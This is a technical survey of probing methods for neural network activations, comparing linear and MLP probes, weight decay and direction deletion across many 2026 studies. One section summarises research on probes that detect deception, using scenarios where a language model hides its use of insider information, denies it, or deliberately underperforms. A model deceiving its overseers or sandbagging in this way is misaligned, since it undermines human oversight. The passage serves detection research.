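A linear probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing about the property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* using random features, which are nonlinear functions of the input with randomly chosen weights. With enough of them, some weighted sum will closely approximate almost any smooth function of the input. Unlike a probe that fits arbitrary labels on a limited number of training examples, as in Cover's result, this probe also works on new inputs.

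In 2016, Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained network reduced a linear probe's error on handwritten digits from 8 percent to 2 percent.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the argument on networks whose inputs depended on just two numbers. They measured how well a linear probe could predict the numbers from the activations (forward R²) and how much of the activations' variance the two numbers could explain linearly (reverse R²). These are the approximate results for networks with 1,024 hidden units:

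| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Trained to output the two numbers | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Same training, with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three additional tests. The first is reverse R², which can distinguish these networks when forward R² cannot. The second is to check whether the leading principal components of the activations are linear functions of the property. The third is to train a probe under one condition and test it under another.

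They applied all three to DINOv3, an image model, using computer-drawn scenes with known positions for people and animals. A linear probe recovered the positions with an R² of 0.88. The positions explained 18 percent of the activations' variance, compared with 2 percent in an untrained copy. The trained model's leading principal components were also more closely related to the positions than the untrained copy's. When the researchers tested probes on scenes drawn in a different style, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one.

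The theorem does not give the width at which random features become sufficient. At DINOv3's width of 768, the trained model still had a clear advantage, so a successful probe there was not just due to having many features. Comparing the model with an untrained network of the same width is a direct way to check this.

A low reverse R² does not show that a property is represented nonlinearly. A language model could represent thousands of concepts linearly, each along its own direction, and each would then explain only a small share of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that reverse R² gives too little weight to rare or low-variance features. Linear probes decoded the positions better from the largest of three DINOv3 models than from the smallest, but the positions explained less of the largest model's variance.

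### Rank, norm and sparsity

The best reason to require linearity is to find out what a linear reader could extract from the activations. The final layer is a linear reader, and so is each neuron in an MLP block before its nonlinear function applies, ignoring the normalization that usually comes first. Linearity is also the right limit for testing whether a weighted sum can recover a property, regardless of what reads it. Neither purpose determines how much further to restrict the probe.

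Invariance under affine transformations does not help in choosing a rank limit, because it holds for a limit of any size. The model's architecture sometimes does help. In an attention head of width 64, *K* and *Q* have 64 rows each, so the rank of the bilinear score cannot exceed 64, and a probe meant to imitate that head should have the same limit. None of these arguments favours rank 10 over full rank for tagging from the final layer.

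The case for any particular amount of weight decay is weaker still. In the DINOv3 experiment, the probe on the untrained copy had an R² of 0.33 under a fixed penalty but 0.66 when cross-validation set the penalty. The untrained copy's activations had less variance than the trained network's, so the fixed penalty restricted its probe more.

Researchers could make weight decay invariant to affine transformations by first whitening the activations, which means transforming them to have equal variance in every direction. Any two affine versions of the same activations then differ only by a rotation, which doesn't change the weight decay penalty. But with equal variances, the penalty in ridge regression doesn't change the predicted classes, apart from the effect of the constant term. A nuclear-norm penalty would still be useful after whitening because it can remove whole directions.

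Sparsity fails Lee and Kondor's test. They fitted a quadratic probe limited to 50 terms, applied random affine transformations to the activations and kept the same 50 terms. The probe's R² fell to −18.3, far worse than always predicting the average. A quadratic probe with all its terms, converted to the new coordinates, reproduced its original predictions almost exactly.

This is another reason not to count individual coordinates of the residual stream. It does not apply to MLP neurons, because their nonlinear function rules out most rotations. Neurons can still be reordered, and ReLU units rescaled, without changing what the network computes. Neither change affects a limit of *k* neurons, but rescaling changes an L1 penalty.

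## Linear and nonlinear probes tried on the same activations

Researchers can check whether linearity matters for a property by training a linear probe and an MLP probe on the same activations. If the MLP does much better, the layer may hold the property in a form that no weighted sum can recover. But the MLP may instead have learned the task itself or exploited the label frequencies, or the linear probe may have had too little training data. If the MLP does no better, the linear probe may already recover everything, or the dataset may be too small for the MLP to learn more.

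### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

The best-known comparison of this kind, from 2022 and 2023, used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from the moves played so far. The model was never given the board, but after training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time.

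They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, using 80 percent of the data for training and the rest for testing. These are the lowest error rates on any layer, in percent:

| Network | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The MLP barely improved on the linear probe on the network with random weights, so it could not compute the board state by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board state, but not in a simple linear form.

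*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. On the best layer, a linear probe's error was 0.4 percent with these labels, down from 25 percent with the original ones. An MLP probe's error with the original labels was 1.3 percent. The new probe could train on up to 3.5 million games, although about 100,000 examples were enough, and it was tested on 1,000 games.

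The relabelling works because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let *m* be +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let *t* be +1 when the current player is Black and −1 when it is White. The disc is black when *m* × *t* is 1 and white when it is −1. If the activations hold *m* and *t* along separate directions, a linear probe can read either one but not their product. An MLP needs only two hidden units to compute the product, because *m* × *t* = |*m* + *t*| − 1 and two ReLU units can compute the absolute value.

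The linear probe's 75 percent accuracy on the original labels suggests that it learned almost nothing about colour. About 53 percent of squares are empty, so a probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score 53 + 47/2, or about 76 percent.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own, so "mine" and "yours" are the natural categories for a network that predicts moves for both sides. Nanda and colleagues showed that the network uses these categories. They pushed the activations along the probe's directions to flip a disc, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues' more complicated edits, based on the MLP probe, averaged 0.12.

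The MLP probe therefore detected that the network tracks the board, which the linear probe on the original labels would have missed. Its success showed only that colour is a nonlinear function of what the network represents, not that the network's own representation is nonlinear.

### A nonlinear syntax probe with no extra weights

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, made Hewitt and Manning's syntax probe nonlinear without giving it more parameters. They replaced the dot products inside its formula for tree distance, ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖², with a kernel, which is a nonlinear measure of how similar two vectors are. With the usual form of the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the distance becomes

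2 − 2 exp(−‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² / 2σ²),

where σ is a fixed width.

With regularization, the RBF probe did significantly better than the linear one in all six languages they tested. They conclude that the activations encode at least some of their syntactic information nonlinearly, and suggest that the RBF kernel works well because it resembles BERT's attention mechanism. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, simplified the design and also found that the RBF probe worked better than the linear one on BERT.

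The formula gives a reason to doubt the conclusion about nonlinear encoding. The RBF distance rises whenever the linear distance rises, so for the same matrix *B*, both probes rank all pairs of words in the same order. The tree with the smallest total distance depends only on that order, so a linear probe could produce any tree that the RBF probe produces. If the RBF probe recovers more of the true trees, training must have found a better *B*. This may be because the RBF distance levels off for words that are far apart, so those pairs influence training less.

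### Factual correctness and another product of labels

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer advantage for MLPs, but its labels have the same structure as colour in Othello. The researchers had three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters answer trivia questions, then appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer. The probe used the activations at that word to predict whether the word correctly described the answer.

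The data were balanced so that neither the answer nor the appended word alone would help a probe. For example, even if wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe cannot score well from length alone, because half of the wrong answers end in "True" and half in "False".

Their MLP had hidden layers of 256, 64 and 32 units. They compared it with three linear probes:

- **Difference of means** scores an example along the line between the average activations of the two classes.
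- **Linear discriminant analysis (LDA)** also corrects for correlations between neurons and for differences in their variance.
- **Logistic regression** used standardized activations and a fixed amount of weight decay.

All the probes were trained on answers to 20,000 TriviaQA questions. The models answered each question many times, which gave 643,000 training examples for Gemma and 1.22 million each for Llama and Qwen. On held-out TriviaQA questions, the MLP's AUROC was 0.76 for Gemma, 0.69 for Llama and 0.73 for Qwen. LDA, the best linear probe, scored 0.71, 0.61 and 0.63. The table shows AUROC on two datasets not used to train the probes. A dash means the score was not significantly above chance.

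| Model and dataset | MLP | LDA | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.703 | 0.667 | 0.616 |
| Gemma, PopQA | 0.653 | 0.558 | – | – |
| Llama, HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.630 | 0.633 | 0.597 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.678 | 0.661 | 0.649 | 0.589 |
| Qwen, HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.643 | 0.612 | 0.671 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.573 | 0.595 | 0.591 | 0.672 |

The MLP came first in five of the six cases, but its lead was substantial in only three. On Qwen and HaluEval it led the difference-of-means probe by 0.007, which is too little to matter with test sets of 1,200 to 6,200 examples. On Qwen and PopQA every linear probe beat the MLP. PopQA asks about obscure subjects, and the models often asked for clarification, which the automatic grading marked wrong.

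The amount of training data strongly affected the linear probes. Bhandari and colleagues first fitted LDA for Llama and Qwen on 20,000 examples. Using all the data raised its TriviaQA score by 0.054 on Llama and 0.033 on Qwen, which closed 41 and 25 percent of the gap to the MLP. If they had stopped at 20,000 examples, they would have mistaken a poorly estimated linear probe for evidence of nonlinearity.

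Tuning probably explains little of the remaining gap to LDA. The MLP's learning rate and batch size were tuned on every layer, and training stopped when validation scores stopped improving. Tuning a regularized version of LDA changed its TriviaQA score by at most 0.010. Logistic regression had no such tuning, so its scores are a less fair comparison.

The harder problem, which Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge, is that the MLP itself may be comparing the appended word with the answer's correctness. Whether the word is the right verdict depends on both. If the activations encode them along separate directions, a linear probe will fail for the same reason it failed on black and white discs, even if correctness is represented perfectly linearly. The linear probes' success on TriviaQA suggests that the models do some of the comparison, since a linear probe would perform at chance if the activations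 only encoded the two along separate directions.

The equivalent of Nanda and colleagues' relabelling would be to train a linear probe to predict the answer's correctness using only examples that end in "True". If this probe performed as well as the MLP, there would be little reason left to think that correctness is represented nonlinearly.

Bhandari and colleagues also tested how many dimensions the MLP needs. They projected Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations onto the leading directions of the training data, chosen without using the labels, and retrained the MLP.

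| Dimensions | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| 256 | 0.744 | 0.736 | 0.656 |
| 64 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.585 |
| 32 | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.540 |
| 16 | 0.688 | 0.683 | – |

With 64 dimensions, the MLP kept most of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA and HaluEval, but it needed about 256 on PopQA, so a limit chosen using TriviaQA alone would be too low for PopQA. On TriviaQA, an MLP with 32 dimensions matched LDA with all 2,304 (0.713 and 0.711), so for this label the nonlinearity made up for the loss of the other 2,272 dimensions.

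### Label frequencies that look like knowledge

An MLP can also reach a high score without extracting anything about the individual example. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or an object's colour, for a total of 72 combinations of model and task. A probe's score was the share of test prompts for which its ten highest-scoring tokens included the right answer, measured at the best layer.

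On object colour, an MLP with 1,024 hidden units scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on all six models. When Nadaf trained the same MLP on random colours, it scored between 0.88 and 0.99. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe that lists the common ones for every object will almost always include the right answer.

Nadaf attributes the control to Hewitt and Liang, but tested it only on inputs that never occurred in training, so the probe could not reuse memorized labels. The control score therefore measures how well a probe can do from label frequencies alone, which was the problem with object colour.

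The other decoders in the study were the logit lens, which applies the model's own final layer to earlier activations, and the tuned lens, which rescales and shifts each dimension before doing the same. Nadaf counted an answer as readable if the score was at least 0.10. For the MLP, the score also had to be at least 0.05 above the control. The answer was readable with the logit lens in 61 of the 72 combinations, with the tuned lens in one more, and with the MLP in another five. None of the decoders could read the answer in the remaining five.

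| Readable only by the MLP | Logit lens | MLP | MLP on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (instruction-tuned), first letter of a word | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 |
| Llama (base), category of an object | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.184 |
| Llama (base), capital of a country | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 |
| Mistral (base), word in capital letters | 0.071 | 0.250 | 0.176 |
| Mistral (instruction-tuned), capital of a country | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.007 |

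The paper's text lists first letters on instruction-tuned Llama among the five combinations that only the MLP could read, but the tuned lens could read those letters too. By the paper's thresholds, the fifth combination is capital letters on Mistral.

The experiment does not establish Nadaf's conclusion that the models encode these answers nonlinearly, because it did not include a trained linear probe. The logit lens is linear apart from a normalization step, but its weights are fixed. A linear probe with learned directions might have decoded the same answers.

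The samples were also small. Each task had 60 to 95 inputs, each phrased eight ways, and a fifth of the inputs formed the test set. Object colour therefore had 17 test objects, so each object changes the score by about 0.06. All the MLPs used the same untuned settings. Each probe's reported score is from the layer that did best on the test data, which slightly favours the real labels over the random ones.

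On some tasks the MLP did far worse than the logit lens. On past tenses, it scored 0.000 in both Gemma models, while the logit lens scored 0.67 and 0.76. This is probably because few of the test answers occurred in training, so the MLP never learned to output those words. The logit lens did not have this problem because it uses the model's own output weights.

### When an MLP has too few examples

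Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, found that an MLP probe had almost no benefit over a linear probe on the Eedi dataset and a small, consistent benefit on ConceptKT. Eedi contains multiple-choice mathematics questions whose wrong answers may be labelled with the misconception behind them, such as rounding down instead of up. The probes had to choose among 23 misconceptions. ConceptKT labels questions with one of 25 mathematical concepts.

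Kavuri and colleagues used six language models and two kinds of prompt, one with the wrong answer and one with only the question, which gave 12 comparisons per dataset. They scored these by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

| Dataset | Labelled wrong answers | Questions | MLP minus linear | MLP higher in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi | 565 | 391 | −0.024 to +0.012 | 1 of 12 |
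| ConceptKT | 15,384 | 3,846 | +0.007 to +0.032 | 12 of 12 |

They interpret the Eedi result as a sign that the information is linearly accessible, but note that an MLP may overfit 565 examples. Overfitting deserves more weight as an explanation. The rarest misconception had 15 examples, which leaves about 12 for training in five-fold cross-validation. The MLP had 128 hidden units and trained for a fixed 20 epochs, without early stopping or a search for better settings. The linear probe also had a fixed amount of weight decay.

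The linear probe could probably also fit any labels on about 450 training examples, by Cover's result, because the activations of all six models have at least 2,048 dimensions. If the MLP did overfit more, it was because of the solution training found, not because only the MLP could fit the training data perfectly.

The Eedi differences are small compared with the noise. Scores varied between the five folds with a standard deviation of up to 0.09, and all 12 comparisons used the same questions, so the MLP's 11 losses are weaker evidence than 11 losses in 12 independent comparisons would be. The ConceptKT result is compatible with overfitting on Eedi, but the two datasets also differ in their labels. Retraining both probes on a few hundred ConceptKT questions would show whether the MLP's advantage depends on sample size.

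### A gain in the early layers only

In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) found that the MLP's advantage depended on the layer of the text encoder in CLIP, a model that matches captions to images. They trained probes to identify which of 16 spatial relations a caption described, then changed the relation, for example from "A cup is on a table" to "A cup is beneath a table". The score is the share of edited captions for which the probe gave the new relation, minus the share expected by chance. They did the same for 12 colours.

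The linear probe was logistic regression, and the MLP had hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. Both took the activations at the end of the caption as input. The spatial relations data had 1,196 training captions and 242 test captions, and the colour data had 1,918 and 482. The MLP used fixed settings, and a fifth of its training captions were held out for early stopping.

| Layer | Spatial, linear | Spatial, MLP | Colour, linear | Colour, MLP |
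|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.001 | 0.020 | −0.009 | −0.021 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 | 0.039 | 0.099 |
| 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 | 0.056 | 0.120 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.165 | 0.025 | 0.074 |
| 8 | 0.070 | 0.111 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.027 | 0.072 |
| 11 | 0.049 | 0.061 | 0.263 | 0.244 |
| 12 | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.292 | 0.319 |
| Word counts only | 0.359 | 0.218 | 0.359 | 0.259 |

Garg and Shani's main conclusion is that CLIP's final summary of a caption loses most of the information about spatial relations, and using an MLP probe did not change that conclusion. On the last layer, the MLP's spatial score was only 0.020 higher than the linear probe's, a difference of about five of the 242 test captions. Both probes scored well below 0.359 on every layer, the score a linear probe achieved from word counts.

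The best layer in the table for spatial relations did change, from layer 4 with the linear probe to layer 2 with the MLP. The linear probe scored only 0.045 at layer 2. For colour, both probes scored highest at the last layer.

The gain in the early layers could mean that they encode the relation nonlinearly, but weight decay could also have caused it. Changing the relation in a caption barely changed CLIP's activations (the cosine similarity between original and edited captions was 0.996 at layer 6), so a fixed penalty may have been too strict there. Tuning the penalty separately for each layer would test this.

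With word counts as input, the MLP did much worse than the linear probe, even though the counts explicitly include the edited word. The MLP's extra capacity probably hurt its performance because there were so few captions and a separate input for every word in the vocabulary.

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) used linear probes in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* because preliminary tests with MLPs led to the same conclusions. The models read descriptions of someone turning left or right several times, drawn from a set of 19,591 examples, and the probes predicted each turn and the direction the person ended up facing.

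For the turns themselves, the MLPs could hardly improve on the linear probes, which were more than 99 percent accurate on most layers. Agreement between the probes is more informative for the final direction. In the vision-language models, linear probes decoded it best in the middle layers and less well in the later ones. If the later layers had only converted the direction into a nonlinear form, an MLP should still have decoded it there.

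## Restricted probes on unfamiliar data and under intervention

Researchers often want a probe that works on new kinds of data, or one whose direction they can use to change a model's behaviour. A restriction can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other, and neither standard measures how much the probe can memorize.

### Weight decay when dimensions are many and examples few

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes to tell factual answers from hallucinated ones in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The answers came from three existing datasets (TruthfulQA, HaluEval and FaithDial), so the models read them instead of generating them. The probes were logistic regressions on standardized activations.

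Software for logistic regression often sets the strength of weight decay through a number *C* that multiplies the loss instead of the penalty. Training minimizes

½‖*w*‖² + *C* × Σᵢ lossᵢ,

so a smaller *C* means a stronger penalty. Dividing by *C* times the number of examples *n* gives the average loss plus ‖*w*‖²/(2*Cn*). The λ used earlier for weight decay on an average loss is therefore 1/(2*Cn*).

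In a sweep on Qwen2.5-7B, *C* = 0.001 gave the highest AUROC on all three datasets. However, the same *C* gives a weaker penalty per example when the training set is larger. With five-fold cross-validation, λ is about 0.15 on TruthfulQA, where the probe trains on about 3,300 examples, and about 0.03 on HaluEval, where it trains on 16,000.

The gain was modest but consistent. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, lowering *C* from 1 to 0.001 raised the average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957 on the best layer and from 0.889 to 0.921 on the last layer. For the base models, the paper reports 0.952 with the strong penalty and 0.928 with none. Another table in the paper lists 0.950 with no penalty, which would make the benefit negligible, but the instruction-tuned results support the larger difference.

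A strong penalty helps here because the activations have so many dimensions. Qwen2.5-7B's have 3,584, so by Cover's result a linear probe can fit any labels on 3,300 examples. When a probe can separate the training data perfectly, larger weights always reduce the loss, so logistic regression without a penalty has no best solution. There are also too few examples to estimate accurately how thousands of neurons vary together, and the estimates are worst along directions with little variance. Weight decay shrinks the weights on those directions most. Whitening the activations first removes these differences in variance and amplifies the noise, and when Lee and colleagues did this, the AUROC fell to 0.790.

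They also tried hard limits on the base models. These are averages over the three models and three datasets:

| What the probe can read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All dimensions, *C* = 0.001 | 0.952 |
| Five directions chosen for their covariance with the labels | 0.941 |
| 200 neurons chosen with an L1 penalty | 0.933 |
| The 100 directions with the most variance | 0.929 |
| Two directions chosen for their covariance with the labels | 0.910 |
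| The difference between the class means | 0.834 |

With 200 or fewer training examples, a probe restricted to three directions chosen using the labels did better than the full probe, but the full probe did better with 500 or more. If *C* stayed at 0.001 throughout, λ would have been 2.5 at 200 examples, so the full probe may have done worse with few examples partly because its penalty was too strong.

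All of these scores come from held-out examples of the same dataset. The difference between the class means pointed in nearly unrelated directions on different datasets, with cosine similarities of 0.08 to 0.15, but the similarity between two halves of TruthfulQA was about 0.85. Even after the researchers adapted Mistral's probes with 500 examples from the new dataset, the average AUROC was 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on that dataset. In a small test on answers a model had generated, the TruthfulQA mean difference scored 0.477, no better than guessing. The sweep therefore shows which penalty is best for new examples from the same dataset, but gives no evidence that *C* = 0.001 would also be best on a different one.

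### The same penalty on every layer

In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) found that the penalty made little difference in the layers where probes scored best. They trained the image model DINOv3 to recognize individual gorillas, then used probes to predict a gorilla's sex or age group from the model's 768-dimensional activations. Neither the probes nor the recognition model had been trained on any of the test gorillas, so memorizing individuals could not help.

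The best layer's AUROC was 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age on new gorillas, and 1.00 on the training images. Varying the penalty changed the AUROC by 0.008 on average in the second half of the network, but removing a single gorilla from the training set changed it by up to 0.016. In the earliest layers, a stronger penalty visibly lowered the score.

The penalty did change which training images shaped the probe. Setting the derivative of the training objective to zero gives

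*w* = *C* × Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ,

where *y*ᵢ is the label of image *i* (0 or 1), *q*ᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to label 1, and *x*ᵢ is the activation vector. The weight vector is a sum of the training images, each counted according to how wrong the probe still is about it. With a weak penalty, the probe fits clear cases almost perfectly, so only the ambiguous ones count for much. In this study, those were often young adult males, which can look like adult females. With a very strong penalty, *q*ᵢ stays close to the overall share of positive labels, and every image of a class counts about equally.

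In that limit, *w* points along the difference between the class means, so increasing weight decay gradually moves a logistic regression from its unpenalized solution towards the difference of means, which scored only 0.77 for sex. For the hallucination probes, AUROC rose from 0.928 without a penalty to 0.952 at *C* = 0.001, then fell to 0.834 for the difference of means.

A fixed penalty can therefore exaggerate how much better late layers are than early ones. Suppose an early layer has an AUROC of 0.75 with its own best penalty and 0.70 with a strong one, while a late layer has 0.91 and 0.90. Using the strong penalty for both increases the gap from 0.16 to 0.20. The late layer scores higher either way, but with the strong penalty, a researcher who counts a concept as present once the AUROC passes 0.72 would conclude that it appears later in the network. Among the late gorilla layers, differences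 of less than about 0.01 don't establish an order, since the choice of penalty alone can produce them.

Lee and colleagues' results on the instruction-tuned models show a real change of this kind, though in the opposite direction. The best layer's lead over the last layer fell from 0.046 at *C* = 1 to 0.036 at *C* = 0.001. The stronger penalty helped the last layer more because its probe had been overfitting. Using validation data to choose each layer's penalty separately avoids both problems.

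An unsuitable penalty can also largely hide a property. *Refit the Probe* trained a probe on 64,000 examples to distinguish 11 nesting depths. Setting *C* to 1/*n* cut its accuracy on one layer from 0.978 to 0.418. That setting is equivalent to λ = 0.5, only about three times the penalty that worked best on TruthfulQA. The probe had little need for such a strong penalty because it had plenty of examples and the activations had just 128 dimensions.

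### Choosing which directions a deception probe can read

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested whether a deception probe transfers better when it can read only a few principal components. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning data unlike the training data.) They trained it on 231 responses from role-play scenarios with an opportunity to lie, and tested it on three other datasets:

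- **Insider Trading Report:** a model acting as a trader has to report whether it used insider information.
- **Insider Trading Confirm:** after hiding its use of insider information, the model has to confirm that it did not use any.
- **Sandbagging:** the model has instructions to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

The activations came from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over each response. Yoo and Skapars kept the 100 components with the most variance in the role-play data. Probes trained on these components from the test dataset itself scored at least 0.869 on all three datasets, so the components contained enough information to detect deception.

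They then looked for smaller sets of components. One method added components greedily, choosing each for its effect on the score on the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data, but choosing the components required labels from the new dataset. The method was meant to show how well a role-play probe could transfer with the right components.

The other method used no data from the new datasets. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast between them, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6. Yoo and Skapars ran the ratings twice and kept the 19 components that scored 6 both times.

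| What the role-play probe reads | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by GPT-5-mini | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| 8 to 15 components chosen with test-dataset labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

GPT-5-mini's choice closed 25 percent of the gap on Sandbagging and 78 percent on Insider Trading Report, calculated as (0.881 − 0.706)/(0.929 − 0.706). On Insider Trading Confirm, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

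These gains came from the choice of components, not from lower capacity. A probe on the 19 components with the most variance has the same capacity, yet it did much worse on both of the harder datasets. When given the full set, the probe relied mostly on components 2 to 12, whereas all but two of the components that helped on Sandbagging came after the 30th. Weight decay would probably increase this reliance on early components, because the later ones have less variance.

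The components that best separated honest from deceptive responses in the new data were also unreliable. A probe on these components, with weights learned from role-play, scored below 0.5 on Sandbagging, so at least some of them must have had roughly the opposite relation to deception in the two datasets.

The experiment used one model, one layer and one training dataset, and Insider Trading Report has only 61 deceptive responses. It compared the 19 components GPT-5-mini chose with the 19 that had the most variance and with the 81 it rejected. A random set of 19 would be another useful control, because leaving out most of the leading components might by itself account for part of the gain.

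### Longer and deeper bracket strings

Keeping fewer components did not help Sharma and colleagues' probes for nesting depth in small bracket-matching transformers. The probes predicted the number of open brackets at each point in a string from a 64-dimensional layer. The researchers trained one probe on strings of up to 64 symbols and tested it on strings of at least 128. They trained another on strings with depths of up to 4 and tested it on strings that reached at least 8.

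| Test strings | Correlation with true depth | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training strings | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Longer | 0.18 | −2.20 |
| Deeper | 0.38 | −1.00 |

They then limited the probe to the top 8, 16 or 32 principal components, and separately raised its ridge penalty from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000. R² on longer and deeper strings stayed negative in every case, meaning the probe did worse than always predicting those strings' average depth. Even on familiar strings, a probe on the top ten components had an R² of 0.08, lower than the full probe's.

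A ridge penalty was unlikely to solve this problem because it pulls predictions towards the average depth in the training data. The average depth was about 1 in the ordinary strings and 5 in the deeper ones. On the deeper strings, a probe that always predicted 1 would have a mean squared error of about 24, with 16 from predicting four levels too low and 8 from the variance of the true depths. Its R² would be about 1 − 24/8, or −2. The original probe's R² was −1.00, so a very strong penalty would make it worse.

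These results are compatible with Yoo and Skapars' success. Choosing components by variance failed in both studies, and Sharma and colleagues did not try another way of choosing them. The studies also used different measures: AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while R² also falls when predictions are in the right order but too low. The depth probe's correlations stayed positive, so its predictions kept some of the right order. Two common restrictions did not fix the probe, but the sweep did not test whether a better choice of directions would have.

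### Deleting the direction that a probe found

To test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, researchers often delete the probe's direction from the activations while the model runs. For a direction *ŵ* of length one, they replace each activation vector *h* with *h* − (*h*·*ŵ*)*ŵ* and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

*Refit the Probe* shows that this usually leaves the information in place. The study trained small networks on three tasks in which the state they need to track is known:

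- **Parity:** whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- **Brackets:** how many brackets are open.
- **Permutations:** the current order of three items after a series of swaps and rotations.

The study deleted the direction and then trained a new probe on the altered activations. The test covered 60 trained networks from five architectures, and in 58 of them accuracy was within 0.02 of its original value.

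The paper explains this with a yes/no property *y* that a layer stores twice, as (*y*, *y*). If the probe reads only the first coordinate, deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read *y* from the second. The model might have used either copy, so the size of the accuracy loss doesn't show whether the model needs *y*.

How a probe is restricted affects what deleting its direction removes. A probe limited to one neuron behaves exactly as in this example. A probe with weight decay would split its weight equally between the two coordinates, so deleting its direction, (1, 1), would remove both copies. Real activations are noisier, and although the probes in the study had weight decay, the new probes still recovered the property.

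For a yes/no property, deleting the difference between the class means works better. Once the means are equal, the best logistic regression on those activations has zero weights, so its predictions depend only on the label frequencies. Lee and colleagues found that this deletion reduced their hallucination probes to an AUROC of 0.499, which they take as evidence that the mean difference is necessary for detection. But this result follows algebraically for a linear probe on any dataset, apart from sampling error, so it is not evidence about hallucinations in particular.

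### Deleting a larger subspace

*Refit the Probe* instead deletes a probe's direction, trains a new probe, and repeats until the probe performs at chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions are gone. It then deletes all these directions from the running model and compares the damage with that from deleting random subspaces of the same size. The table shows what share of its above-chance accuracy the model lost. Mamba is an architecture that updates a running memory instead of using attention.

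| Task and model | 32 probe directions | 32 random directions | All probe directions | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 0.516 | 0.000 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.368 | 0.000 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Permutations, transformer | 0.491 | 0.004 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Permutations, Mamba | 0.427 | 0.000 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
| Brackets, transformer | 0.829 | 0.038 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
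| Brackets, Mamba | 0.564 | 0.032 | 0.699 | 0.307 |

The models depended on something in these subspaces. On brackets, the comparison at 32 directions is more informative than the one at 100, because deleting 100 random directions also does serious damage.

It is less clear that the models depended on the property itself. Parity has two classes, so removing one well-chosen direction would be enough to stop a linear probe from predicting it, but the procedure removed an average of 66 to 100 directions, depending on the architecture. Those directions probably carried other information too, and removing random directions controls only imperfectly for the loss of that information.

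After the study deleted 23 directions from the last layer of one Mamba network, a new probe for parity scored 0.514, close to chance, but the model's accuracy did not fall. This is puzzling because the output layer comes almost directly after this layer, so a linear probe should have been able to detect any parity information the output layer could use. The probe may have missed a weak signal, in which case the deletion was incomplete.

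The paper also reports inconsistent losses from deleting a single direction, at most 4.9 percent on parity in one place and averages of 19 and 32 percent in another. The main argument does not depend on these figures, because the new probes recovered parity in either case.

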